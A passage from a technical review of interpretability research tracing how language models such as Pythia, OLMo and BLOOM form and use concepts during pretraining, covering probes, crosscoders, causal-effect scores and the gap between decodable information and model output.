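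One reason for the delay is that the unembeddings, which score the possible next words, are still changing. He and colleagues took activations from Pythia-1B at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The unembeddings from that step scored "is" above "are", but those from the end of training scored "are" higher on the same activations. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for subject number was almost perfect by step 512, when the model's own choices were still at chance.

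They also trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the unembeddings learned. The faster the unembeddings learned, the sooner the model's output caught up with a probe for how common the next word would be. The final losses were nearly the same. When a model starts to answer correctly can therefore depend on a training setting that has little effect on the finished model.

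Wang and colleagues also asked whether the training loss is sensitive to a concept's directions. They computed how a small change in each activation would change the loss, then measured what share of this sensitivity lay along a probe's directions. The probe's score is the log₂ of the ratio between this share and the share expected by chance. For example, 15 directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would hold about 1.5% by chance, so a share of 5.9%, four times as much, gives a score of log₂ 4 = 2. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random labels and called the result Concept Energy.

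In Pythia-410M, Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of 12 concepts, and in Pythia-1B for 9 of 12. The order depends on which point in the Concept Energy curve is used. The point at which half of a concept's total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for only 4 of 12 concepts in either model. The paper also warns that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a concept.

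Their word-frequency results show why decodability can also mislead later in training. Pythia-410M's predictions moved away from plain word frequencies after step 256, but a probe could still read those frequencies from the activations.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

To follow a feature's role through training, one has to find the same feature at each checkpoint. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint don't solve this, because feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. For a given token, let x_c be the activation at checkpoint c. The crosscoder computes

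f = ReLU( [sum over c of E_c x_c] + b )

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f records how active each feature is and is the same for every checkpoint. The matrices E_c and D_c differ between checkpoints, and each column of D_c is the direction of one feature at checkpoint c. Training makes the reconstruction x̂_c close to x_c and penalises each feature's activity times the length of its direction. If a feature doesn't exist at a checkpoint, its direction there shrinks towards zero.

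Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the untrained model and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. At that point most features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A concept direction from before step 1,000 may therefore be useless soon afterwards, even if the concept persists.

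Simpler features tended to peak earlier, but the correlation between peak time and complexity, as rated by another language model, was only 0.31. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence came later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The length of a feature's direction still measures decodability. Ge and colleagues found that longer directions went with lower linear-probe error (average correlation −0.87). To test whether the model uses the features, they estimated how much each one contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end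 of a phrase such as "near the desk".

He and colleagues applied a crosscoder to the unembeddings themselves. In Pythia, the unembeddings changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, about when Ge and colleagues saw the activations change direction.

### Comparing a feature's effect at different checkpoints

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared checkpoints directly by causal effects. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. For Pythia, the main crosscoder covered checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and had 16,384 features for the middle layer.

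The test was again agreement between subject and verb. For each prompt, they computed

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when its activity is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the right verb. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) of a feature at checkpoint c is then

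|effect at c| / [sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints]

The table gives this score for some of the Pythia features, with the researchers' own descriptions of what activates them:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
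| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on these tests rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. The features behind it kept changing, as detectors for particular words and word pieces lost influence and detectors for whole grammatical classes gained it. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. A model can therefore change how it solves a task while its accuracy stays flat.

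This shift could make the offsets between singular and plural nouns more nearly parallel. Separate features for plurals in "-ans" and "-ists" add different vectors to different words, whereas a feature for all plural nouns that refer to people adds the same direction to each of them. Bayazit and colleagues didn't measure offsets, so this is a guess. The shift is also compatible with the theory that strong, widely shared modes appear first, because a broad direction could exist early without much affecting the choice of verb.

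RelIE is a ratio, so effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give the same scores as effects ten times smaller. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by looking only at the features with the largest effects. RelIE also ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears to have kept its role.

As a check, they removed the ten most important features one at a time and measured the effect of each removal. In one agreement test, which compared Pythia after 128 million and 1 billion training tokens, the ratio of the effects at the two checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE but only 0.32 with a score based on the length of the directions. RelIE's advantage was usually smaller than this, and in a few OLMo comparisons the length-based score did slightly better.

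The crosscoder also misses more of what the model does at later checkpoints. Replacing Pythia's activations with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The researchers labelled the features by hand and found early ones harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the contrast between crude early features and meaningful late ones.

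In BLOOM, features became shared across languages during training. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English. Other features, such as one for relative pronouns like "who" and "que", worked in several languages and mattered about equally at all three checkpoints (6, 55 and 341 billion tokens). By the last checkpoint, the most important features for number agreement overlapped much more between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, although accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion tokens. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

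### How much of an activation do the predictions need?

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* how small a part of an activation is enough to preserve a model's predictions. They studied seven models, including OLMo-1B and three sizes of Pythia, at eight checkpoints each. They split the activations at six layers into components using four standard methods, such as singular value decomposition. They then gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activation from the weighted components and ran the rest of the model on it.

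An optimiser chose the weights, with a small penalty for every component it kept. In one version it tried to reproduce the activations, and in another to preserve the model's predictions. These are the medians across the seven models:

| Goal | Components kept | Change in predictions, relative to the original loss | Accuracy lost | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the activations | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
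| Preserve the predictions | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an activation error of 1. The second set of weights therefore loses nearly all the variation in the activations, but the predictions barely change.

This is possible because the later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For small errors, the change in the predictions is roughly half the sensitivity times the squared error. If the sensitivity is 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, an error of 0.5 along the first changes the predictions by 0.5, while an error of 3 along the second changes them by only 0.045. A measure that treats all directions alike, such as the share of variance explained, doesn't account for this difference in sensitivity.

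Each intervention changed the output of only one feed-forward block, at one position in each text, so the results don't show that a model uses only 6.6% of what it represents. A transformer adds the block's output to a vector that bypasses the block, so most of the information reaches the later layers anyway. In 21% of the prediction-preserving solutions for OLMo-1B, and 31% of those for ModernCamemBERT, a French model, no component had a weight above one half, which means the predictions hardly depended on the block.

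The gap between 73.0% and 6.6% also depends on the penalty, which was 0.001 per component for both goals. Removing the whole activation raises the reconstruction error by about 1, so each of the 385 components used for Pythia-160M reduces the error by about 0.0026 on average, well above the penalty. For OLMo-1B, with 1,025 components, the average is about 0.001, roughly equal to the penalty. This probably explains much of why the reconstructions kept 75% of the components in Pythia-160M but only 21% in OLMo-1B. If deleting the whole block changed Pythia-160M's predictions by 0.1, the average component would account for only 0.00026 of that change. This is below the penalty, so when the goal was to preserve predictions, the optimiser would discard most components even if each contributed a little. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two goals at equal size or equal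 accuracy.

Even a fair comparison would show only that the kept components are sufficient. If two components carry the same information, the optimiser can drop either one, including one that the unmodified model uses. The components also aren't labelled or matched between checkpoints, so the experiment can't show when a direction for gender or tense comes into use or, despite the paper's title, when any concept becomes sufficient.

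One result does fit the idea that strong directions matter most. The loss was usually more sensitive to components that accounted for more of the activations' size, with typical rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 within each model. But this result is about components of a block's output rather than modes of a co-occurrence matrix.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

For subject–verb agreement, the gap between probe and output is largest early in training and then narrows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a gap that grows. Each of their prompts assigned a one-word task to each of six items, added some distracting text and asked for the task of one item. They then trained a probe to read the right answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. For Pythia-1.4B, they report these counts from 400 prompts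 per checkpoint:

| Training step | Model wrong | Probe right among these | Model gave the right answer at least 1/6 | Model gave it less than 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 11 | 64 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 10 | 64 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 22 | 134 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 78 | 147 |

The last two columns split the probe's correct cases by the probability the model assigned to the right answer among the six candidates. The model made fewer errors as training went on, and the share of those errors in which the probe was right rose from 23% to 83%. Random guessing among the six tasks would be right about 17% of the time.

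The counts don't trace individual prompts, because the saved files don't identify them. The researchers also chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, so some of the rise could come from a better choice of layer. A second implementation, which shared no analysis code with the first and kept the layer fixed, also showed a growing gap in Pythia-1.4B. It showed no clear sign that the probe began to improve before the model did, and the gap did not grow significantly in Pythia-410M.

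A model can choose the wrong answer even when the information needed to identify the right one reaches its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, A and B. The model's score for A is always 0, and its score for B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, so it is wrong whenever B is right, but the right answer can always be worked out from B's score.

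To look for such a loss, they trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the model's scores for the candidate answers. They detected no difference between the two on 193 errors at the end of training. This is weak evidence that nothing is lost, because the decoders were right only 14% and 18% of the time on these errors, about as often as a guess among the six tasks. The decoders had few training examples and were tested on new wording.

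At step 1,000, pushing the activations of Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer repaired only 9 of 324 errors. At step 8,000, pushing them towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298, compared with 12 for a random push of the same size, so the later layers could already respond to the right direction. Pushing towards the probe's answer repaired only 56 of those 298 errors, but 174 of 271 by the end of training. The failures of probe-guided steering at step 8,000 therefore probably came largely from wrong answers by the probe.

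Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on example conversations cut its wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400. Probe accuracy also rose, from 79% to 95%, so the model may have become better at representing the pairings, better at using them, or both.
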